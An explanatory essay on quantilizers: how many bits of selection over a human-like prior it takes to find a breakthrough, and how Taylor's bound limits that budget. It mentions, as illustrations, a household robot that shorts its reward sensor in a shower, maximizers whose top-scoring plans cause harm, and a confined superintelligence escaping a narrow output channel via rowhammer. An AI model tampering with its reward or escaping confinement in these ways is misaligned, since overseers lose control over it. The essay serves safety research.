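# How many bits of selection it takes to find a breakthrough under a human-like prior

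## What is a human-like prior, and what does a bit of selection measure?

In AI safety, mild optimization means any design that deliberately limits how hard a system selects for its objective. Under maximization, by contrast, designers write down a score for outcomes and the system searches for the action that scores highest. If the score leaves out something the designers care about, the top-scoring action may sacrifice it. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Similarly, a system built to lower cancer rates might raise the rate of another fatal illness.

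Imitating people avoids much of this, because a machine that does what a person would have done poses the same familiar risks as a person. But if hardly anyone given a problem would solve it, a faithful imitation will hardly ever solve it either. The natural compromise is to let the imitation make many attempts and keep one of the better ones.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, formalized this compromise as a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of some trusted distribution by a score, discards all but the top fraction q, and draws one output at random from those that remain.

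Suppose a thousand people each write a plan for shortening a hospital's waiting list, and a forecasting program scores the plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one at random from the hundred best-scoring plans. A maximizer would search all conceivable plans for the one with the best forecast, which could well be a plan that turns patients away. The quantilizer can pick such a plan only if a person wrote it, and any single plan among the top hundred has a 1% chance of being picked.

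The trusted distribution is called the base distribution. It is a human-like prior when it consists of what people, or a faithful imitation of them, would produce for the task. The score is a proxy for what the operators want and may differ from it. The target set contains every output that would count as solving the task, and the base probability, p, is the chance that one draw from the human-like prior lands in that set. If one plan in fifty would actually halve the waiting list, then p is 0.02, regardless of how the forecasting program scores those plans.

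Nobody can write down a human-like prior explicitly, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on text by people and then prompting it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task. According to the post, a single sample from such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people given a task rarely do either. Selection is supposed to make solutions to the chemistry problems common while keeping takeovers rare.

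### Counting halvings

To say how much selection that takes, one needs a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed one in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the outcome that a process achieved. Count all the outcomes that are at least as good by the process's own ranking, and divide by the size of the whole space. The result is a fraction that shrinks as the achievement becomes more remarkable. The logarithm to base two of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits:

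bits = log2(size of the whole space ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes hits a target of two in eight, or one in four, which is 2 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. If there are infinitely many outcomes, or some are more likely than others to begin with, a probability measure replaces the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore restates the quantity in terms of the default probability, which is the probability of doing at least as well without any optimization.

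Bits directly measure how strongly a quantilizer selects. Keeping the better half of the base distribution is one bit of selection, and keeping the better half of that half is a second. In general, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q applies log2(1/q) bits, so the hospital's top tenth amounts to about 3.3 bits.

The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using utilities but doesn't find a satisfactory formula. The flaw matters little for breakthroughs, because the only distinction of interest is between solved and unsolved, and the target set already specifies it.

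The measure also depends only on how small the target is, not on the work needed to hit it. Blind sampling needs about a million draws on average to hit a twenty-bit target once, but a search that can detect when it is getting closer may need far fewer. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that, by this standard, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had in effect conceded the point in the post itself, where he proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence.

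A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a third objection, which is statistical. Yudkowsky treats a large number of bits as evidence that an optimizer was at work. The commenter replied that to detect an optimizer, one should compare the probability of the exact event with and without an optimizer, instead of adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good. If every optimizer around manages at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. This seems right about detection, but it doesn't apply here, because we assume a selector is present and measure how large a region it has to hit.

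### Bits from where?

Yudkowsky's definition is "relative to some prior measure", and a figure in bits means nothing without one. His example is a book with its letters shuffled at random, which would take far more than a trillion reorderings to match Shakespeare. A play of 100,000 characters, over an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, is one of about 2^475,000 strings. If fluent English carries roughly one bit of surprise per character, a common estimate, then only about 2^100,000 of those strings read as English. Under a prior of random typing, it therefore takes about 375,000 bits of selection to get English at all, and more to get a good play.

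A playwright already knows English, plots, characters and what audiences will tolerate. If one in ten thousand professional plays were as good as the play in question (the number is invented), finding one that good among them would take about 13 bits of selection.

The number of bits needed to find a car also depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky observes in *Optimization* that a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would give a car of any kind. The same finished car takes fewer bits if the baseline is running vehicles, or Corollas with the parts of the air conditioner mixed up. The essay *counting arguments and ai*, which argues against inferring difficulty from the size of a search space, notes that a green opsin, a light-sensitive protein in the eye, is very improbable as a protein assembled from scratch but fairly easy to make from a red one.

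In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky points out that a solution may seem obvious to a person, and so count for little, even though a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. By "presuming a base level of intelligence", he writes, people measure the improbability of a solution that would take them some effort, rather than the improbability of the same solution coming from a noise generator. Using a human-like prior means making that presumption deliberately, so the bits measure only the selection needed beyond what people do easily.

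He warned that taking human impressiveness as the primitive measure leads to difficulties, because it depends on how humans compact a search space and at what level they approach a problem. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a related worry, that the number of bits depends on what one takes to be the default. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. One commenter called working out the default distribution "the entire problem", and also found it odd that a measure of something in the world should rest on probabilities, which belong to an observer's picture of the world.

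These are serious objections to a general theory of optimization, but they have less force here because the baseline is part of the machine. The system draws from a particular sampler, and p is the fraction of draws that land in the target set. One could in principle estimate p by running the sampler many times and checking the results, without any view on what impresses people.

The choice of which people to imitate still matters. Suppose a member of the public would solve a certain problem once in ten million attempts and a specialist once in a thousand. Then log2(1/p) is about 23 for the public and about 10 for specialists, so imitating specialists reduces the selection needed by about 13 bits. But the narrower group may not be as safe to imitate as the broader one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a prompt asking for an extremely capable person raises the odds of bad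 outcomes along with the quality of the work.

Arguments about the space of all possible plans therefore settle very little here. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the space of plans is exponentially large, that most plans for curing cancer fail, and that most of those that would work acquire resources in ways unfriendly to human values, since those values take many bits to specify. That may be true if every possible plan counts equally, but oncologists don't choose plans that way. Their proposals already reflect a great deal of medicine and a fair amount of ordinary decency, which is why sampling from people is attractive. A commenter on the dialogue points out that the same argument could be made about beating a grandmaster at chess, where its conclusion is plainly false. To tell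 a hard task from an easy one, we need p for each task under a stated prior, which counting all plans doesn't provide.

### One text or any text that works

A second way to get an absurdly large number, even with the right baseline, is to use the probability of one exact text. Any particular long text is enormously improbable, including a dull one. At one bit per character, a fluent mathematician has a chance of about 2^-5,000 of writing a given 5,000-character proof word for word. This does not imply that finding a proof takes 5,000 bits of selection.

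Let T be the target set, here all correct proofs of the theorem in any wording, and let x be one member of it. To write x is to write something in T and, given that, to write x in particular, so the probabilities multiply:

P(x) = p × P(x given T)

Taking logarithms of the reciprocals turns the product into a sum:

log2(1/P(x)) = log2(1/p) + log2(1/P(x given T))

If one attempt in 1,024 gives a correct proof, the first term on the right is 10 bits and the second is 4,990. Those 4,990 bits specify which correct proof it was, including the notation, the order of the lemmas, and the choice between "hence" and "so". Finding a correct proof takes only 10 bits of selection, since these other details don't need to be selected for.

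Yudkowsky's chess example in *Optimization* uses the same distinction. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can confidently predict that the machine will win, but not what the final position will be. His coin example shows why a target is needed. Every string of thirty coin flips has about one chance in a billion, so getting an improbable string shows no optimization unless somebody preferred some strings to others.

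p is therefore only as well defined as the target set. If a drug programme counts one named molecule as success, p may be tiny. If it counts any compound that treats the disease, p is larger, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. If it counts anything a referee would find promising, p is larger still but not very informative. Anyone estimating the bits in a breakthrough should state which definition of success they are using.

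### Does a person have a distribution?

Readers of the quantilizer proposal have doubted an assumption made so far, that there is a range of things a person might produce. A very good model of a particular person in a particular situation might predict a single output with near certainty. The base distribution would then be close to a single point, so selecting from its top tenth would change almost nothing. A worse model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's errors, and we could learn little about the person from it.

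When a person doesn't produce a plan, it is usually because they happened to think of something else, not because they considered the plan and rejected it. So the distribution should cover what the person might have happened to think of. One could vary the order of options on a list, make the simulated room slightly warmer or colder, or put a random word in the person's mind beforehand, and collect the outputs across these small changes. Each method is unsuitable for some decisions. For example, changing the temperature is a poor choice when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, because temperature is relevant to that decision.

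This reply seems adequate as far as it goes, and models trained on the text of many authors have a further source of spread, since a prompt that names only the task doesn't specify who is writing. But it also means that the designers choose how wide the human-like prior is. Small disturbances to one chemist on one afternoon may never produce the idea that would solve the problem, in which case p is effectively zero and no amount of selection helps. Wider disturbances, or more chemists, may make the idea possible, but may also allow stranger and more dangerous outputs. Estimates of p for real breakthroughs depend on this choice, which could easily shift them by several bits in either direction.

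Once the baseline and the target set are fixed, though, the question is whether finding a breakthrough takes more bits of selection than a safety guarantee allows. About log2(1/p) bits of selection beyond imitation are needed to make a solution likely, and each bit weakens the bound that Taylor proved on how much harm a quantilizer can do.

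## How do base probability, quantile, bits and KL divergence convert into one another?

A breakthrough with base probability p takes exactly log2(1/p) bits of selection if a quantilizer has to succeed every time. Other selectors and lower success rates require different numbers of bits, and the number measured by KL divergence can be less than half the number measured by density ratio. For now, the conversions assume a perfect proxy, which ranks every true solution above every failure. A real proxy also ranks some failures near the top, so these results are a best case.

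### Quantilizers

Of the thousand hospital plans, twenty would halve the waiting list (p = 0.02). With q = 0.1, a quantilizer keeps all twenty among its hundred plans, so a random pick succeeds with probability 20/100, or 0.2. With q = 0.02, it keeps exactly the twenty solutions and always succeeds. Any smaller q also guarantees success, but it throws away good plans for no gain. In general:

s = min(1, p/q)

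To reach a success probability s, one therefore sets q = p/s, which takes this many selection bits:

log2(1/q) = log2(1/p) − log2(1/s)

If success has base probability p, guaranteeing it takes log2(1/p) bits of selection, or 5.6 bits for the hospital. A one-in-two chance of success takes one bit fewer, and a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten fewer.

The KL divergence follows from the density ratio. Before selection, each plan had a chance of 1 in 1,000. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to 1 in 100 for the plans it keeps and lowers it to zero for the rest. Everything it keeps thus has a density ratio of 10, or 1/q. Write P(x) for the probability of an output x under the base distribution and S(x) for its probability after selection. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over selected outputs:

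KL = Σ S(x) × log2(S(x)/P(x))

A quantilizer multiplies the base probability of every output it can select by the same factor, 1/q. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log2(1/q) bits. Its selection bits and the logarithm of its largest density ratio have the same value.

A quantilizer can be run by sampling, without a list of all possible outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws from the base distribution until an output's score reaches a threshold, then returns that output. If a single draw meets the threshold with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by 1/w, and has a KL divergence of log(1/w). It is therefore a quantilizer with q =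 w. If only true solutions meet the threshold, then w = p, and finding a solution takes 1/p draws on average. Some runs take much longer, though. When p is small, about 37% of runs have found no solution after 1/p draws, and about 5% have found none after 3/p.

The number of draws also gives an estimate of the KL divergence when w is unknown. For a run that stops at draw M, the estimate is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1). Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of this sum over many runs equals the KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A run that stops at draw 1,001 gives an estimate of 7.5 nats, or 10.8 bits. A single run is a noisy estimate, and the method doesn't help if no run finds a solution.

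### Best-of-n

Operators who can't wait indefinitely may fix the number of draws in advance and keep the best. With a perfect proxy, best-of-n fails only if all n draws miss the target set, which happens with probability (1−p)^n. So:

s = 1 − (1−p)^n

When n is far below 1/p, the chance of at least one success in n draws is about n × p, so doubling the draws roughly doubles the chance. For small p, the chance is about 63% after 1/p draws, 95% after 3/p draws and 99% after about 4.6/p draws.

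To find the KL divergence, give each output a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws ranks below v only if all n do, which has probability v^n. The density ratio at rank v is the rate at which this probability grows with v:

density ratio at rank v = n × v^(n−1)

The ratio is n at the very top of the ranking and falls off below it. Its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) × ln v. For the best of n draws, ln v averages −1/n, so:

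KL = ln n − (n−1)/n nats

The formula subtracts a term because the winning draw usually falls a little short of the top. This term is nearly one nat for large n. Best-of-1,000 therefore comes to about 8.5 bits by this formula, compared with 10.0 bits for a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000, although the largest density ratio is 1,000 in both cases.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. Its derivation treats ranks as continuous, so that no two draws tie. But a language model has a finite number of possible outputs, and each takes up an interval of ranks as wide as its probability. In the formula, the density ratio rises across each interval, but a single output has only one ratio, the average over its interval. Replacing unequal ratios with their average can only lower the KL divergence.

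The paper's simplest example is a fair coin whose proxy prefers heads. The best of n tosses is heads with probability 1 − 2^-n. The probability of heads can at most double, from one half to one, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, but the best-of-n formula gives 8.5 bits at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The 1-bit limit also applies to a quantilizer. With q = 1/4, the top quarter of the coin's distribution is all heads, so the KL divergence is 1 bit, not log2(4) = 2.

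In an example closer to the search for a breakthrough, a model has five possible outputs. The best has probability 10^-4, and the other four are equally likely. After a hundred draws, best-of-n has almost certainly found the second-best output but probably not the best one. The KL divergence is then about 2.0 bits, while the formula gives 5.2. The KL divergence rises substantially only as n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to turn up, and it can never exceed log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits.

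The formula is looser when the same output is likely to come up twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. Even for best-of-a-million, this is negligible for long texts such as the 5,000-character proof, which has a probability of about 2^-5,000. The overshoot matters much more for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 draws.

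Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same bound without requiring every output to have a different score. He first computes the KL divergence between the largest of n exponentially distributed random numbers and a single such number, which is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. An order-preserving function can turn these random numbers into the scores of the draws. If the function maps different numbers to the same output, the KL divergence can only fall or stay the same, so the formula is an upper bound. It is exact when the scores are continuous and each score belongs to one output.

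Beirami and colleagues also compare methods by win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution. For best-of-n it is at most n/(n+1), so best-of-999 can reach 99.9%. But if p is one in a million, best-of-999 finds a solution in only about one run in a thousand. Nearly all of its win rate comes from beating ordinary failures, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a method finds breakthroughs.

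### What any method must pay

Other methods, such as guided search or further training, might find solutions with far fewer draws. But two lower bounds hold for every method, because they depend only on how often its outputs are in the target set.

The first bound concerns the largest density ratio. Suppose the base distribution puts probability p on the target set T and the method puts probability s on it. If the density ratio of every solution were below s/p, the solutions' probabilities after selection would add up to less than s. So at least one solution must have:

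density ratio ≥ s/p

In bits this is log2(s/p), exactly what a quantilizer with q = p/s pays.

The second bound concerns the average. For a solution x, P(x) = p × P(x given T), as before, and likewise S(x) = s × S(x given T). The same holds for failures, with 1 − p and 1 − s. The logarithms then separate, and averaging gives:

KL = s × log2(s/p) + (1−s) × log2((1−s)/(1−p)) + s × K1 + (1−s) × K2

Here K1 measures how far the method has changed the relative probabilities among solutions, and K2 does the same for failures. Both are KL divergences, which are never negative, so:

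KL ≥ s × log2(s/p) + (1−s) × log2((1−s)/(1−p))

Recording only whether each output is "solved" or "unsolved" discards all other distinctions between outputs, so the KL divergence computed from these labels can't exceed the original. Mroueh's proof uses the same rule.

A method reaches this minimum if it moves probability from failures to solutions and changes nothing else. For example, a system could toss a coin, then return a random solution on heads and an ordinary draw from the imitation on tails. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which rewards good outputs and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base model, also reaches it in principle. Beirami and colleagues note that the ideal result multiplies each output's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. With a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure, this multiplies the odds of a solution by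 e^(1/β) and preserves the relative probabilities among solutions and among failures. Raising the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in two multiplies the odds by about a million, which takes a β of about 0.07.

For a small base probability p, the minimum KL divergence needed to reach success probability s is close to s × log2(1/p) minus a correction of at most one bit. Halving s therefore cuts the required KL divergence by about half but lowers the required density ratio by only one bit. The table gives both bounds for s = 0.5, along with the number of draws that blind sampling needs.

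| Base probability p | log2(1/p), in bits | Average draws to the first solution | Draws for a 95% chance | Minimum KL at s = 0.5, in bits | Minimum largest density ratio at s = 0.5, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 6.6 | 100 | 300 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 10^-4 | 13.3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 10^-6 | 19.9 | 1 million | 3 million | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| 10^-9 | 29.9 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 13.9 | 28.9 |
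| 10^-12 | 39.9 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 18.9 | 38.9 |
| 10^-30 | 99.7 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^30 | 48.8 | 98.7 |

Each tenfold drop in p adds only 3.3 bits but multiplies the draws needed by ten. At a thousand draws per second, a million draws take about 17 minutes, a billion take 12 days and a trillion take 32 years, so blind sampling can't practically reach the last row. Beirami and colleagues consider n below 1,000 the range of practical interest, which is up to about ten bits.

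Other methods can reduce the number of draws. One variant of best-of-n selects after each block of text instead of after the whole output. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with n ten times smaller. It does not change the two lower bounds.

### One in a million, worked through

Suppose a draw from the prior is a solution with probability p = 10^-6. A quantilizer with q = 10^-6 then keeps only solutions, so it always succeeds. It takes a million draws on average and applies 19.9 bits of selection, whether calculated from p, q or the KL divergence.

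Best-of-a-million succeeds 63% of the time. Its KL divergence is at most log2(1,000,000) minus 1.44, or 18.5 bits, and comes very close to this if the outputs are long texts and the proxy gives each one a different score. If the proxy only reports pass or fail, the KL divergence falls to 11.7 bits, the minimum for s = 0.63. This is because the system returns a random solution if it has found one and a random failure otherwise, which leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The 6.8-bit difference comes from ranking solutions against each other and failures against each other.

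If a 50% chance of success is enough, a quantilizer can use q = 2 × 10^-6, which gives a KL divergence of 18.9 bits. Half of the outputs it keeps are solutions, and the other half are the highest-ranked failures, which also become 500,000 times more likely. The coin-tossing system also succeeds half the time, but its failures are ordinary human work, and its KL divergence is 9.0 bits.

| Method, for p = 10^-6 | Success | KL, in bits | Largest density ratio |
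|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 10^-6 | 100% | 19.9 | 1,000,000 |
| Best-of-a-million, every output scored differently | 63% | 18.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Best-of-a-million, pass or fail only | 63% | 11.7 | 632,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2 × 10^-6 | 50% | 18.9 | 500,000 |
| Coin toss between a solution and an ordinary draw | 50% | 9.0 | 500,000 |

The last two rows have the same success rate and the same largest density ratio, but one KL divergence is about twice the other. The coin-tossing system makes each solution 500,000 times more likely (18.9 bits) and each failure half as likely (−1 bit). It returns solutions and failures equally often, so its KL divergence is the average of the two values, 9.0 bits.

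Most of the gap between 9.0 and 18.9 bits comes from taking logarithms before averaging, which greatly reduces the weight of a very large ratio. Averaging over failures explains only part of it. The average of the ratios is about 250,000, only a factor of two below the maximum, while averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of a ratio of 500.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what selection can achieve with an imperfect proxy, and makes a related distinction between two measures of how well a base model covers the good responses. Average-case coverage is the mean density ratio of an ideal policy relative to the base model, without a logarithm, while uniform coverage uses the largest ratio. The paper shows that best-of-n can match the best achievable performance if uniform coverage is good and n is well chosen, but has no such tight guarantee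 when only average-case coverage is good. The maximum matters because, as the density ratio derived above shows, best-of-n never makes any output more than n times as likely. If an ideal policy makes some output 500,000 times as likely, best-of-n can't reproduce that policy with n below 500,000, even if the policy's average ratio is modest.

The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that give more weight to large ratios as a parameter called the order increases. At order one they equal the KL divergence, which is the mean log ratio, and as the order goes to infinity they approach the maximum log ratio. Mroueh's bounds for best-of-n give 18.5 bits for best-of-a-million at order one, 18.9 at order two and 19.9 in the limit. These figures differ little because best-of-a-million with fine-grained scores nearly always returns a sample close to the top. For the coin-tossing system, the corresponding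 figures range from 9.0 to 18.9 bits.

Someone who wants to limit selection to five bits must therefore specify whether the limit applies to the KL divergence or to the largest density ratio. If the KL divergence is capped at 5 bits, a system can still find a one-in-a-million solution about 29% of the time. If every density ratio is capped at 32, which is also 5 bits, the success rate can't exceed 32 in a million, about nine thousand times lower. A guarantee against rare catastrophes has to account for the largest ratio, because a catastrophic output may be among those that selection favours most.

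### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits of output

Bits of selection can also be interpreted as bits of communication. *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a November 2021 forum post by itaibn0 available on GreaterWrong, argues that a quantilizer with q = 2^-n performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. Either system can match the other if given a fixed number of extra bits, the same for every n.

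Suppose the base distribution gives the best strategy that n bits can specify a probability of at least 2^-(n+c), where c is some constant. The strategies at least as good as this one then make up at least a fraction 2^-(n+c) of the distribution, so a quantilizer that keeps only the top 2^-(n+c) must choose one of them.

For the other half, suppose a pseudo-random number generator produces a long list of strategies sampled fairly from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them falls in the top 2^-n of the distribution, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. The optimizer can specify that strategy by outputting a short fixed program that generates the list, along with the strategy's position on it, which takes n bits plus a constant. A perfect optimizer with that much output can choose this strategy or a better one.

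The first half depends heavily on the encoding. A strategy that takes n bits to describe must have a probability of roughly 2^-n, so the base distribution must favour strategies with short descriptions. In a reply, itaibn0 suggested that random behaviour might have this property on its own. For example, a random sequence of actions might type a short program into another computer and then shut the machine down, so that the remaining random choices have no effect. The second half requires an optimizer that can communicate a strategy by sending a program that computes it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a distribution over computer programs, but the first is doubtful for a human-like prior, because people may almost never think of an idea even if it takes few bits to describe.

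itaibn0 concluded from the equivalence that quantilizers are a failure. According to the post, the institute that proposed them had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally been dissatisfied with the idea. If quantilizing is equivalent to this, it should have the same problems.

Commenters replied that this leaves out the base distribution. Random motor commands would nearly always leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, but suppose people steering it with a joystick make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 over an imitation of these people does better than they do, and under a perfect proxy it always succeeds. It is equivalent to a human imitator that gets its random seed from a superintelligence limited to two bits of output.

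Choosing among seeds illustrates the equivalence for a human-like prior without the doubtful encoding assumption. A trained imitator turns each seed into one output, so an optimizer with 20 bits can choose among 2^20 seeds, or about a million human-like plans. If it chooses perfectly, this is best-of-n with n = 2^20. For a solution with p = 2^-20, it succeeds 63% of the time, or 98% with two extra bits. The quantilizer with q = 2^-20 succeeds every time, so the post's constant amounts to a couple of bits here.

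This also weakens the conclusion that quantilizers fail. As plain text, 20 bits are fewer than three characters, far less than an AI could say in a brief conversation with its operators. Objections to letting a confined AI talk freely don't automatically apply to one that can only pick a number between one and a million, particularly when each number stands for a plan that a person might have written. The objections become more relevant as n grows, and at 100 bits the optimizer would choose among about 10^30 plans.

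One commenter argued that the two descriptions suggest different internal mechanisms, and so perhaps different risks. A superintelligence confined to two bits might still affect the world by another route, such as rowhammer, an attack that changes data in computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. We have less reason to expect this from a program that draws samples from an imitator and discards the low-scoring ones, even if its outputs have the same distribution.

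## How many bits can be spent before the safety guarantee is empty?

A quantilizer makes each output it keeps up to 1/q times as likely as before, and this includes the harmful ones. Taylor's bound follows from this fact alone. Let c(x) be the cost of an output x, meaning whatever harm it does that the proxy fails to count. The cost may be zero or any positive number, and nobody has to know what it is. Then:

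expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

To prove this, recall that the quantilizer's probability of returning x, S(x), never exceeds P(x)/q. Multiplying both by c(x) preserves the inequality because costs are never negative, and adding over all outputs gives:

Σ S(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) × c(x)

Suppose one of the thousand hospital plans would cause 100 deaths that the forecasting program fails to predict, while the others would cause none. A random plan then causes 0.1 deaths on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes 1 death on average if the deadly plan scores in the top hundred, and none otherwise. With q = 0.01, the worst-case average rises to 10 deaths, a hundred times the average for a random plan.

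The bound also covers indirect harm. A common objection to systems that aim for a good enough result is that building a maximizer is an excellent way to get one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. The bound applies to a plan to build a maximizer as it does to any other harmful output, so selection can make the plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was among people's plans.

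### Why the quantilizer is the best choice under ignorance

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among all methods that guarantee, for any cost function, an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

If a method gave some output a density ratio above 1/q, it would violate the requirement for a cost function that is positive only on that output. So every density ratio must be at most 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap, because it raises the best-scoring outputs to the cap, starting from the top, until all the probability is used up.

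The theorem therefore depends on the operators knowing nothing about the harm except its average under the base distribution. If they knew that the only deadly hospital plans were those that turn patients away, they could delete those plans and select much harder among the rest.

The guarantee also requires that a quantilizer return only outputs people might have produced. If a method can return an output with base probability zero, the average harm from human outputs doesn't limit the harm that output can do. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this affects many algorithms that combine imitation with optimization. Some choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any single action has base probability zero, so an algorithm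 that always chooses the best one loses the guarantee.

*Another view of quantilizers* arrives at the same design from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize for it. The post assumes that the proxy overestimates the true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. In the worst case, the whole overestimate falls on the outputs the method favours most, so a quantilizer's true value is its average proxy score minus k/q. Some quantilizer achieves the best such guarantee. The post also allows the system to do nothing, which is preferable when the guaranteed value is below zero.

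For an all-or-nothing task, this gives a simple rule. Say that a breakthrough is worth B and a failure is worth nothing. As long as q is at least p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q, so its guaranteed value is:

B × p/q − k/q = (B × p − k)/q

Selection multiplies the benefit and the possible harm by the same factor, so it cannot change the sign of the guaranteed value. If the chance of a breakthrough makes one ordinary human attempt worth its average hidden harm, the best choice is q = p, because selecting further would add possible harm but no benefit. If one attempt isn't worth the harm, no amount of selection can guarantee a positive value.

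### From the bound to a budget

When the concern is a catastrophe, set the cost at 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others. The expected cost of a draw from the base distribution is then the catastrophe probability r, and the bound becomes:

probability of catastrophe ≤ r/q

Operators with a tolerated risk R can rely on this bound only if r/q is at most R. So q must be at least r/R, which limits the amount of selection:

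selection bits ≤ log2(R/r)

Suppose that one human-like draw in a billion is catastrophic and that the operators tolerate a 1% risk. (Both numbers are invented.) Then q must be at least 10^-7, and the budget is 23.3 bits. If they tolerate only 0.01%, the budget falls to 16.6 bits. Each tenfold increase in r cuts the budget by 3.3 bits.

To succeed with probability s, however, a quantilizer needs q to be no larger than p/s, even with a perfect proxy. A suitable q exists only if:

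p/s ≥ r/R

Rearranging this gives p/r ≥ s/R. The operators choose s and R, and the base distribution determines p and r. With s = 0.5 and R = 1%, breakthroughs must be at least 50 times as common as catastrophes among human-like outputs, however rare both are.

An easy task can therefore fail the test while an extremely hard one passes. In the hospital example, p = 0.02, so if one plan in a thousand is catastrophic (r = 0.001), breakthroughs are only 20 times as common as catastrophes. A quantilizer that succeeds half the time then has a bound of 2.5%, which is above the limit. For a problem with p = 10^-15 and r = 10^-18, the ratio is 1,000 and the same success rate gives a bound of 0.05%, even though blind sampling would never find a solution in practice.

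The next table keeps r at 10^-9 and s at 0.5.

| Base probability p | Quantile q | Selection bits | Bound on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 12.3 | 0.0005% |
| 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 | 18.9 | 0.05% |
| 5 × 10^-8 | 10^-7 | 23.3 | 1% |
| 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-9 | 28.9 | 50% |
| 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-12 | 38.9 | none (the formula gives 500) |

Finding a one-in-a-million breakthrough takes 4.3 bits less than the limit. Finding a one-in-a-trillion breakthrough exceeds the limit and gives a probability bound of 500, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

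Best-of-n has nearly the same budget, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. Its risk is at most n × r, so n can be as high as ten million in this example. Finding a one-in-a-million solution half the time takes about 693,000 draws, so the risk is at most 0.07%.

Under this condition, a quantile can be too wide or too narrow. If q is above p/s, the quantilizer keeps too many mediocre outputs and succeeds too rarely. If q is below r/R, the remaining outputs could be mostly harmful. For p = 10^-6, the acceptable values of q run from 10^-7 to 2 × 10^-6, and for p = 10^-12 there are none. Sometimes the only way to score highly is to do harm, and then changing q won't help because the problem is the proxy.

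One proposed variant chooses among outputs that score within a set margin of the best possible score, instead of among a top fraction of outputs. This avoids mediocre outputs but is more likely to select only harmful extremes. It also has no fixed bound on harm, because the outputs within the margin could be an arbitrarily small fraction of the base distribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a related condition for agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent's average true reward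 falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes displayed reward can fall short by nearly 1.

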